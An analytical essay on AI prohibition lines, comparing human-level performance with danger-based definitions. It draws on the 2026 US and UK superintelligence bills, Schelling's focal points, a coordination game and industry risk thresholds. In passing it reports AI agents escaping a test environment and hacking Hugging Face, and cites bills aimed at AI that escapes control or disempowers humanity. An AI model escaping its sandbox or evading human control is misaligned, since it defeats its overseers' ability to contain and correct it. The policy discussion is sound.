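# Human-level performance as a prohibition line for AI: recognisability against true risk

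## Two ways to draw a line that AI may not cross

A prohibition line is the level of ability above which nobody may build or run an AI system. One candidate is human-level performance, which means doing a broad range of mental tasks as well as people do. People disagree about which people and which tasks should count, but almost everyone thinks they understand the idea. That may help governments that distrust each other to agree on a limit and to notice when someone breaks it. However, nobody has shown that danger begins at this level. A system could become able to cause a catastrophe well before it matched people across that range of tasks, or only long after.

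Two bills from September 2026 draw the line in different ways. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to forbid AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide range of mental work, and also AI that could disempower humanity. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to forbid systems that could overpower the state, and its definition does not compare AI with people. The two bills belong together politically, and Perrigo (2026) reported on them together in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

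### The calls for a ban in 2025

Both bills target artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, had called for a prohibition on developing it until most scientists agreed that developers would do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the idea. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind present-day AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) copied both conditions into a draft bill on data centres the following March. The letter sets conditions for lifting a ban but contains no test by which an inspector could decide whether a particular system falls under one. That omission is reasonable in an open letter but would be a serious gap in a statute.

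Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed a statutory definition of superintelligence in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which they introduced in 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* paraphrases the definition as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and may be able to modify itself to escape human control. The definition requires all three traits, so a program that equalled people at most mental work but needed a fresh instruction at every step would fall outside it.

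S. 2938 would set up a federal testing programme rather than ban superintelligence. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or escape human control. Officials would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Legisletter records no floor debate on the bill. A loose definition does limited harm in a law of this kind, because an official who misjudges a system only misdirects a study, whereas Sanders and Casar attached prison terms to their definition.

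### The US bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. In his announcement, Sanders cited a July attack in which AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the two had not yet released the bill's full text. Their description of what they meant to ban changed over the next three weeks.

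Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". The two introduced the bill on 23 September. Their release that day, which the Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

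The later wording is probably the better guide to the current bill. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, paraphrased it in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and did not mention systems that only match it. But the release and the news report only describe the bill, and a court would apply the text of the statute.

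The change in wording can determine whether a system is forbidden. Suppose examiners agreed on a list of 100 kinds of mental work, and a system did as well as people at 40 of them, better at 30 and worse at 30. It would match or exceed people at 70, surely a broad range, so the 3 September wording would forbid it. But it would exceed them at only 30, which is not most, so the 23 September wording would allow it. Under the later wording, a developer could also keep a system exactly level with people at everything and stay within the limit based on human performance. None of the descriptions specifies whether "human" means an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive.

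The Sanders–Casar ban applies to a system that meets either of two tests, a comparison with people or a harm clause, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal definition requires several traits at once. In the summary of 3 September, the harm clause covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The release of 23 September adds destroying humanity. By accepting either test, the sponsors have in effect declined to choose between drawing the line at human ability and drawing it at danger. A further clause on "precursor" traits widens the ban so much that it would outlaw AI that leading laboratories have already built, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

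Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and reviews in place. This measure relies on yet another kind of line, the amount of computation used in training. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause applies to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. An auditor with access to a developer's records could estimate that number without judging how clever the system is or what damage it could do.

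The sponsors seem to use both tests because they regard them as nearly the same. Sanders told the Associated Press that a superintelligence "when it becomes smarter than human beings could act independently of human control", and Casar spoke in the release of AI "too powerful for humans to control". But being smarter than people is different from being beyond their control. A system might be cleverer than its operators and still run on a machine that they can switch off, and one that is stupid at most things might be very hard to get rid of, as some computer viruses already are. If AI systems gain both properties at the same time, one line is enough, but that they will do so needs evidence.

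The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both are in committee, according to Landes. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, though the Associated Press thought it unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 2026. But the two bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends at the start of January 2027, and the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Reason quotes Casar's call for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. President Donald Trump, who could veto either version, told the United Nations in September that "we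 will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

### The UK bill

Sobel's bill is the work of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence as a threat to human survival. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, and ControlAI sees a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

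Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines the forbidden system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must stem from the system's capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a legal commentary published after Sobel introduced the bill, quotes the same definition almost word for word.

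This is an outcome definition, which identifies the forbidden system by the harm it could do rather than by measuring its abilities against human performance. Section 3 would cover an AI that could paralyse the police and the army, and exclude one that could do nothing of the kind, however well either did in school examinations. But an outcome definition can specify the harm too narrowly. A system that taught one of its users to make and spread a deadly pathogen could kill a great many people without neutralising or subverting any authority, so section 3 on its own arguably does not cover it.

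Under ControlAI's draft, an individual who builds such a system intentionally or in reckless disregard of the risk could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The bill has little prospect of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP without government backing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely succeed because Parliament gives them so little time. On 8 September, the day Sobel was to present the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked Andy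 Burnham to back the ban, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. The House of Commons was due to debate the bill's general principles at its second reading on 13 November 2026. No press report of a debate or vote that day has surfaced, so the outcome is uncertain.

### The example of a speed limit

The difference between the two definitions is an old one in law, and speed limits illustrate it. On a country road with a sharp bend, the danger level is the speed at which a vehicle will leave the road. It depends on tyres, load and weather, and might be 95 km/h for a sports car on a dry day and 60 km/h for a loaded van in the rain. For AI, the danger level is the unknown level of ability at which a system could in fact cause catastrophe.

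A council sets a speed limit of 50 on a bend, although the physics of the bend doesn't single out that number. The limit's merit is its legibility, which is how easily different parties can understand a line and agree whether someone has crossed it. A driver, a police officer and a magistrate can all read a speedometer, even if they disagree about most other things.

A legible rule leads to two kinds of error. Over-inclusion means that the rule forbids something safe, as when the sports car takes the dry bend at 70 and breaks the law but endangers nobody. Under-inclusion means that the rule permits something dangerous. If there is black ice on the road and the van slides at 35, a driver who takes it into the bend at 45 obeys the law and still crashes. A lower limit would have prevented the crash, but it would also have slowed many more sports cars that were safe.

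The safety margin is the gap between the level that nobody must reach and the level at which people have to stop. It is 10 km/h for the van in the rain (from 60 down to 50) and 45 km/h for the sports car, and the van on ice has none. The same sign therefore gives different vehicles very different margins, and the council can calculate them only because it has some idea of which speeds are dangerous.

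The council could instead forbid drivers to take the bend at a dangerous speed, without setting a number. In principle, this rule avoids both kinds of error, since it lets the sports car through and stops the van, on ice as well as in rain. But the driver and the officer must now each estimate the danger, and it may take a crash to show which of them was right. Outcome definitions generally have this difficulty, and it becomes a legal problem when someone's liberty depends on the answer.

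Sobel's definition resembles the rule against dangerous speeds. The American comparison with human performance resembles the speed limit sign, though its sponsors made it less clear by wording it three ways in three weeks. The comparison could be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. An AI that only did translation, bookkeeping, legal drafting and customer service, and did them as well as people, might well count as matching them over a broad range while threatening nobody. The comparison would allow an AI that was bad at most of those tasks but very good at breaking into power stations, and the harm clause would stop that AI only if it could go on to disempower humanity. Because "or" connects the two tests, an AI is forbidden if it meets either one. The harm clause can therefore reduce under-inclusion, but it can't exempt a harmless AI that the human comparison forbids.

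The choice is harder for AI than for speed limits. Road engineers have friction tables and long accident records, and if they set a limit too high, they can lower it after the first crash. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and a society might not be able to revise its rule after one. There is also no instrument that measures AI ability as directly as a speedometer measures speed.

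Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, and ControlAI's draft would commit the UK to working for one. An easily recognised line matters more between rival states than on a road governed by one council, because each state will stop only if it can see that the others have stopped at the same place. This is why human level attracts interest as a focal point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious.

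A shared term is not enough to draw the line. Common Dreams reported that Trump had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. If officials do so, "super intelligence" will mean all AI in one American document and only the prohibited kind in another. A line defined by comparison with what people can do would keep its meaning despite the change of terms.

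Some would therefore set the legal limit at human-level performance because it is recognisable, and accept that it may miss the danger level by an unknown distance. Others would set the limit at the danger level, even if rival governments then interpret it differently. A third option is to set the limit so far below both that it matters much less exactly what human level means or where the danger begins.

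## The case for human level as the line everyone can recognise

The argument for choosing a line because people can recognise it comes from the study of limited war. In two books of the 1960s, Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, asked how enemies who distrust each other and can barely talk still hold some of their weapons back. He thought they keep to the limits that each can expect the other to think of, even if another limit would be fairer or prevent more damage. If rival AI powers are in a similar position, a government choosing a prohibition line should ask early on whether its rivals would pick the same one.

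### How enemies settle on a limit

Schelling began with people who want the same thing and only have to match their choices. He asked an informal sample to imagine meeting someone in New York City, with no place agreed and no way of getting in touch. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The booth's only special merit as a meeting place is that each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling admitted that the choice may have reflected where he asked the question, New Haven, Connecticut. Visitors from Beijing might have chosen the Statue of Liberty instead.

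A focal point also works better if it is the only one of its kind. In another of his puzzles, two parachutists with identical maps have to find each other. When the map showed one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. When it showed many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads.

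Enemies want different limits, though each may prefer a poor limit to none. Many limits would then be acceptable to both, and they have no reason to stop at any one of them unless something makes it stand out. Schelling wrote that someone who has demanded 60 per cent can come down to 50 and hold out there, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep sliding. Similarly, an army can retreat to a river and make a stand, but if it retreats a hundred metres beyond the river, nobody can see why it wouldn't retreat another hundred.

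Limits of kind therefore tend to last better than limits of degree. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages of the second book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), in which Schelling used poison gas as his example. The European powers that fought the Second World War had signed a protocol against chemical weapons in 1925, but he doubted that this was why they held back, because the only real penalty for using gas was that the enemy would use it too. Each side could expect the other to understand "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. A rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might have treated the two sides more equally, but neither could have counted on the other to choose the same version. If they had guessed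 differently on the first try, they might have lost the chance of any limit.

Nuclear weapons are the more useful precedent for AI, because the line against using them does not depend on how much damage a particular weapon would do. Schelling (2005) pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that by the end of the Eisenhower administration engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, had already called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons "false" in 1953, and wanted to break it down. He had a point if damage is what matters. Yet the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using even a small nuclear weapon.

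One explanation Schelling gave is that once a government has used a small nuclear weapon, there is no natural place to stop. Critics of the neutron bomb, which kills with radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings, had a similar worry. They feared that generals would be tempted to use it because it seemed milder, and that this would blur the line for all bigger weapons. The Carter administration did not put the bomb into production. American arms controllers even rejected a 1970s scheme to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground, because they were willing to forbid something useful to keep the rule simple.

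The nuclear line also grew stronger as it aged. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used an atomic weapon, and Schelling took him to mean that the years had become an investment nobody wanted to throw away. But he warned that opponents can wear down such a line. According to one history he cited, Dulles was interested in using atomic bombs at Dien Bien Phu, where the French were under siege in 1954, partly to get the world used to them. An AI company that disliked a prohibition line could similarly wear it down by asking for an exemption for one plainly beneficial medical system.

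Fear of retaliation could explain much of this restraint without any theory of focal points. It is a good reason to want a limit, but it does not explain why the limit ran between nuclear and conventional bombs rather than between large and small ones. And in Afghanistan, the Soviet Union's immediate opponents had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The examples therefore give Schelling's account some support, though he chose them himself and the limit held in most of them.

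### Choosing a line as a game

A small game can represent the argument. Suppose that two countries, one leading in AI and one following, must each choose one of four prohibition lines but cannot bargain fully. If they choose the same line, both stop there and gain; otherwise no limit holds and neither gains. Suppose also that the leader would prefer any of the other three lines to human level, while the follower prefers human level. Each cell of the table lists the leader's gain first.

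| Leader's choice | Follower: human level | Follower: 10^26 operations | Follower: 10^27 operations | Follower: expert finding of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human level | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 10^26 operations | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 10^27 operations | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Expert finding of danger | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

Each of the four matching pairs is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium the two will reach, and if both chose at random they would match only one time in four.

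Now suppose that human level stands out. The leader believes that the follower will choose it with probability q, and will otherwise pick one of the remaining three lines at random. The leader's expected gain is 2q if it chooses human level and 3 × (1 − q)/3, or 1 − q, if it chooses any other line. Human level is the better choice when 2q is greater than 1 − q, which happens when q is above one third. So the leader can do better by accepting the line it likes least even if it thinks the follower will probably choose another, because it can't tell which of the other three the follower would choose.

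With only one alternative to human level, the leader would need to be more than 60 per cent confident. If there are k alternatives that nobody can tell apart, q has to exceed 3/(3 + 2k). People therefore have more reason to choose a distinctive line when it has many indistinguishable alternatives, as with the single house among the crossroads.

Schelling tested a simpler version with a questionnaire. If both players named heads, player A would get $3 and player B $2, and if both named tails, the prizes were reversed. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads, so most B's were willing to take the smaller prize. But at those rates a random A and B would match only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if both tossed coins, so a faint focal point like "heads" evidently helps only a little.

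The game also assumes that neither country wants to cheat. If the leader could gain 5 by racing on while the follower stopped, it would do so whichever line they had agreed on, and a focal point would not help. Human level can only work as a line if each country would rather both kept to the limit than break it alone. A government might prefer this because it fears superintelligence whoever builds it, or because it expects its rival to notice a breach and start racing again. The rival is more likely to notice if the line is easy to recognise.

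Unlike the parachutists, governments can talk to each other. Schelling thought that focal points matter even then, because a negotiator who could still give way a little needs a reason to stop where he is. He remarked that a car salesman whose lowest price is $2,507.63 is practically begging the customer to take off the $7.63. But he also conceded, in the extracts in Isegoria, that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn the line across Korea almost anywhere. Diplomats could likewise write an AI treaty with fifty pages of definitions. The case for human level is therefore stronger where governments are holding back without a treaty, or where they have one and suspect each other of breaking it.

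### What a comparison with people offers

A minister, a general or a voter can understand the idea of a machine that does a job as well as a person. Most people would need someone to explain the 10^25 computing operations in the Sanders–Casar bill. The comparison with people also works across countries, because every country already judges people's competence through examinations, apprenticeships and professional licences. Officials in Beijing and Washington could therefore both apply familiar kinds of tests to a machine, though they might still disagree about which abilities matter most.

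Human level can also look like a difference in kind, even though ability rises by degrees and nothing particular has to happen when a machine reaches it. On this view, AI below the line helps people do their work and they can check the results, while AI above it can do without them. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful here than it appears, because the nuclear line corresponds to a physical fact. A nuclear weapon of any size works by a nuclear reaction and a conventional bomb does not, although this doesn't determine how much damage a bomb will do. Nobody knows of a similar fact about a machine that has just reached human level.

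That does not necessarily disqualify human level as a line. Schelling did not require a limit to correspond to anything in nature, and he cited lines of latitude as limits that armies had observed. "They are merely lines on a map, but they are on everybody's map", he wrote in a passage that Isegoria reprints. Everyone may recognise human level as a line too, but people seem to disagree about where it is.

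The remaining advantage is that a breach can become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Suppose the intelligence services of six countries each suspect that a laboratory has used more than the permitted number of operations to train a model. Each government might say nothing, because it is unsure what the others know and would rather avoid a quarrel. But if the laboratory's system beats surgeons, engineers and lawyers at their own work on live television, no government can pretend to have missed it, and each knows that the others can't either. Schelling wanted stable limits that nobody could cross without an overt and dramatic act, so that both sides would know the agreement was in danger.

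A developer could cross the line unnoticed by keeping the system to itself. An atomic explosion is hard to hide, but a company might use a human-level system internally for months before outsiders learned of it. The breach would become common knowledge only if somebody tested the system against people and published the result.

### Which AI policies stand out

The forum post *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* considers which AI policies are Schelling points, another name for focal points. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. The post's clearest example is the slogan "Shut it all down", which it associates with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. A policy this simple is supposed to survive retelling, because someone who hears a garbled version can work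 out what everyone else must be supporting and correct it.

The post contrasts the slogan with a conditional version, which would call for a shutdown only if AGI models turned out to deceive people and seek power unprompted. It objects that every condition gives interested parties something to adjust in their own favour, and makes the same objection to a ban on training above a certain number of operations. An outsider can easily grasp that a model is big, and a truthful developer can report exactly how big. But size has no natural stopping place, so whatever limit supporters propose, someone can ask why it should not be ten times higher or lower.

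This objection is fair when a number has just been proposed, but it weakens once the number has a history. The post allows that a particular figure might become a focal point in time. Some lines of latitude have become borders, though they too come from a continuous scale. If several governments wrote 10^25 operations into their laws, each might come to expect the others to use that figure simply because it was already in their laws.

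Supporters of a human-level line tend to overlook that it has a version of the same problem. The exact counterpart in AI to Schelling's "no gas", if there is one, is "no AI", and hardly anyone wants that. A ban above human level permits some AI, so it must stop somewhere along a scale, as the retreating army does. It can succeed only if human level is as obvious a stopping place as the river. MIRI's demand illustrates the difficulty. Its slogan is all-or-none, but according to the post, the institute wants governments to pause research on smarter-than-human systems, so someone still has to decide when a system has become smarter than people.

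Some focal points would lead away from any limit. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* lists "We must beat China" as one, and notes that this policy tends to make its own premise true, because the more the United States does to hold China back, the more reason China has to treat AI as a matter of survival and to race. The post also predicts that "Only One Org", under which a single organisation does all AGI research and everyone else is forbidden to, would win more support than a shutdown, because fewer people would have to give up what they want from AI. It cites no survey or vote, so this is best read as an informed guess. Still, it suggests that a policy can be easy to recognise without being cautious.

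One commenter doubted that focal points matter much. They argued that people first adopt an idea because it suits them and is easy to communicate, and only later coordinate around it. If so, sponsors can't make human level a focal point by writing it into a bill; they would first have to persuade a great many people to want it. The same commenter suggested an "AI summer", in which developers would pause fundamental research and society would enjoy the AI it already has, making the status quo the line. Schelling regarded the status quo as a strong candidate for a focal point in most negotiations, but in AI it changes every time a company releases a better model.

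### Aguirre's three conditions

The most developed proposal for a line near human level is *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025). He wants governments to keep AI below a threshold at which it would have a high degree of autonomy, meaning that it acts without human direction, as well as of generality, meaning that it copes with many kinds of task, and of intelligence, meaning that it does mental work well. He uses "full" AGI to mean a system that matches or exceeds the most capable humans in all three.

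A chess program may be far better than any person at chess, but it lacks generality. A chatbot may discuss almost anything and still need a person to direct it. Aguirre thinks that people are so effective because they combine intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that an AI with the same combination could replace them wholesale. He draws the line at that combination because of what such a system could do, which leaves open whether rival governments would agree on the same line.

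Aguirre's proposal has an advantage over a plain comparison with people because it lets developers keep building what he calls Tool AI, which may be very capable as long as it avoids the triple combination and stays under human control. A simple ban might catch an AI that only did translation, bookkeeping and other office work. Under his proposal that AI would remain legal if it worked under close human direction, because it would lack autonomy.

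Aguirre himself complains that "human-level" is vague, because people differ so much in their ability at any given kind of mental work that there is no single human level. He adds that intelligence has many dimensions, so even if everyone agreed on the human standard for each, an AI would be far above it in some and below it in others. He also mentions leaked documents that reportedly showed a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defining AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. He therefore replaces the single term with a series of levels, which he describes as points on continuous spectra.

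| Level | What the system can do | Examples given in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | Performs tasks at an average human level, and sometimes better | o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive | Performs most tasks at a human expert's level, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
| Full AGI | Performs roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or beyond expert level | None |
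| Superintelligence | Far surpasses humans in all domains, including their combined expertise | None |

On this classification, AI had already reached the average human level by early 2025. If governments took "human level" to mean the average person, they would be agreeing on a line that companies had already crossed, and there could be no unbroken record like the one that impressed Johnson. Full AGI is at the other extreme. Aguirre says no human has intelligence of this kind, and compares it to the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts. Someone who takes "human level" to mean one competent person is picturing a much less capable machine.

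Suppose that in the game "human level" has three meanings (an average adult, a trained professional and the best person alive), and that each country choosing it picks a meaning at random. The leader's expected gain from choosing human level then falls from 2q to 2q/3, and the leader has to be more than 60 per cent confident that the follower will choose human level in some sense, up from one third. The ambiguity cancels the whole advantage that the line had gained from having three rivals.

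The three conditions say more about what a forbidden system is like, which would help a court. But an inspector must decide whether each property is "high", and a company can dispute any of them. It might have an employee click "approve" at every step and argue that the system isn't autonomous. Adding detail can also weaken a focal point. Schelling asked people to divide, without communicating, a $25 tax between incomes of $100 and $150, and most settled on $10 and $15. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most went back to equal shares. He observed that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can exploit this by finding several definitions for every term, and an AI company that wanted no limit could do so with the word "human" alone.

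For enforcement, Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves negligence. The comparison with people would be used to explain to the public what kind of AI the policy is meant to prevent, while auditors would count operations. This may be more practical than asking inspectors to recognise human level, but it again relies on a number with no natural stopping place.

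### Recognition against coverage

Even if human level is the easiest line to agree on, it may leave much of the danger in place. A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a human-level line has a 40 per cent chance of being one that governments agree on and keep, and that it would then remove half of the danger. Another line, which follows the danger closely, would remove 90 per cent, but has only a 10 per cent chance because rivals would interpret it differently. If a failed line removes nothing, the expected reductions are:

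- human-level line: 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20
- danger-based line: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

On these invented figures, the cruder line is more than twice as good. The ranking flips if the human-level line would remove less than 22.5 per cent of the danger, since 0.40 × 0.225 is 0.09, or if the danger-based line has a better than 22 per cent chance of success. A supporter of human level therefore has to show that a good part of the danger lies above that line, though not that danger begins there. If an AI that is mediocre at most things can cause most of the catastrophes, even a universally respected ban at human level would accomplish little.

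The calculation treats the chance of agreement and the reduction in danger as independent. They may well be linked, because governments find it easier to accept a line that forbids little of what they want to build. If so, the 40 per cent chance of agreement might apply only to a human-level line set so high that it removes far less than half of the danger.

False reassurance could also change the result. Once a human-level ban is in force, legislators might assume that anything below the line is safe and stop paying for inspections and security. Suppose these precautions would have removed 27.5 per cent of the danger, and governments drop them whenever the human-level line succeeds. The line's net contribution then falls from 50 to 22.5 per cent, and its score falls to 0.09, the same as its rival's. The loss would be greatest where the ban seemed to be working best, with no violations, because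 nobody would be looking for dangerous systems below the line.

The calculation also leaves out the order of events. Schelling's remark about gas suggests that governments which try for an exact danger-based line and fail may find it harder to agree on anything afterwards, which favours starting with the line they are more likely to agree on. A simple limit that held for ten years could also give rivals some experience of trusting each other and make a stricter one easier to negotiate. But by then they might be too attached to the familiar line to move it, even if new evidence showed that it was in the wrong place.

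## The case for a line that follows the danger

A government that bans some AI systems wants to prevent catastrophes, and human-level ability is only a sign that a system might cause one. If that sign often does not match the danger, a law that relies on it will forbid useful systems and permit harmful ones. People will eventually notice, and the law may then lose the broad support that made a recognisable line attractive.

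Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described a useful system that a ban might forbid. He did so in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded in late 2025 and released by Shapira. Tegmark is an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Ball imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, packed a century of progress in some sciences into a decade, and was better than anyone at legal reasoning and writing code. He expects something like it by about 2030 and doubts that it would threaten humanity. A line based on human performance across a broad range of mental work would probably forbid it. If Ball is right about the danger, the public would give up a great deal of science for no extra safety. He may be wrong, since the system he imagines also speeds up AI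 research, the activity that Casar's "skinny bill" is meant to restrict. But under a danger-based line, the regulator would at least have to examine that ability, and the system's mathematical ability would be irrelevant.

Ball also gave an example that suggests the opposite error, though he was arguing against a ban. Some models learn from genetic sequences instead of language. They can't draft a contract or hold a conversation, so a line based on comparison with people over a broad range of tasks would not cover them. Ball said such a model can already simulate the kind of evolution that makes viruses more virulent, though he called the work he had seen early.

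The loss of support is harder to demonstrate. A commenter on *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a forum post from September 2025, cited the former US ban on assault weapons. Congress wanted to reduce gun deaths while letting hunters keep their rifles, so it listed particular models and features. The commenter thinks that much of the list concerned whether a gun looked military, and points out that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. This is one person's reading of a bitter dispute, but a gun owner who can point to a legal rifle deadlier than an illegal one has some reason to call the law arbitrary. An AI company could make the same complaint if the law banned a medical system but allowed a more dangerous hacking tool.

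### Lists of dangerous abilities

One way to follow the danger is to list what a system must not be able to do. The list might include helping someone to make a weapon that kills thousands, carrying out a major cyberattack, and doing AI research without people. Large developers already keep such lists in their safety frameworks, which are documents that match abilities to precautions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published these frameworks. The three mostly covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. A developer whose model reaches a listed level may usually proceed once it has put safeguards in place, but a prohibition line based on the same list would not allow this.

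Koessler and colleagues compare ability with two other measures that a regulator might use. Computation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Society cares about the probability of harm, but nobody can estimate it reliably yet. Ability falls between the two in both ease of measurement and relevance to danger, so they recommend it as the main trigger for now. Human-level performance is also a measure of ability, but it includes bookkeeping and translation alongside the few skills that could be used to kill people.

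The developers' wording is less exact than this might suggest. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls an ability "High" if it would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and "Critical" if it presents "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". Severe harm means thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. The definitions quantify the harm, but not how large an increase is significant or how probable a meaningful risk is.

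*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about "meaningful uplift", the usual phrase for how much a model helps someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Its authors think the phrase identifies the right worry but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, though this point is the authors' own.

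Suppose that 5 out of 100 untrained people complete a laboratory task with an ordinary internet search, and 9 out of 100 complete it with the model's help. One inspector reports that the model nearly doubled the success rate, while another reports that it added four percentage points and that 91 people still failed. Both have read the phrase correctly. Koessler and colleagues would favour the second measure, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks.

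The inspectors must also agree on what to compare the model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines for the added risk, and that some compare the model with human performance. If the baseline includes AI that is already on sale, a ban can fail through a series of small steps. If the limit were three percentage points above existing models, ten successive releases could each legally add two points, and the tenth would be 20 points above the original risk. A prohibition line would therefore need a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI, even though that will be harder to measure as AI spreads into ordinary work.

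Even a precise list of abilities would follow the danger only roughly. Jackson and colleagues describe abilities as sources of risk, because the harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well the targets can defend themselves. Ball made a similar point about biology. He had worked on policies that require companies that sell custom DNA to check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen. Where such checks work, the same model is less dangerous, but a fixed list would still forbid it.

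*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a system has crossed such a line. This is a sensible standard, and it amounts to requiring legibility. The phrases above would probably fail it, but a list could pass if it replaced "meaningful" with a named task, a fixed baseline and a maximum success rate. The list could even use the comparison with people, by forbidding a system that plans the production of a pathogen as well as a trained virologist does. Most people could understand that line, and it would not involve bookkeeping.

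### A tolerable probability of harm

The other way to follow the danger is to set a limit on the risk itself, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. It might state that an AI system must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Regulators in other industries have used such limits for decades, and the figures below come from Koessler and colleagues' survey.

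| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | At most 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
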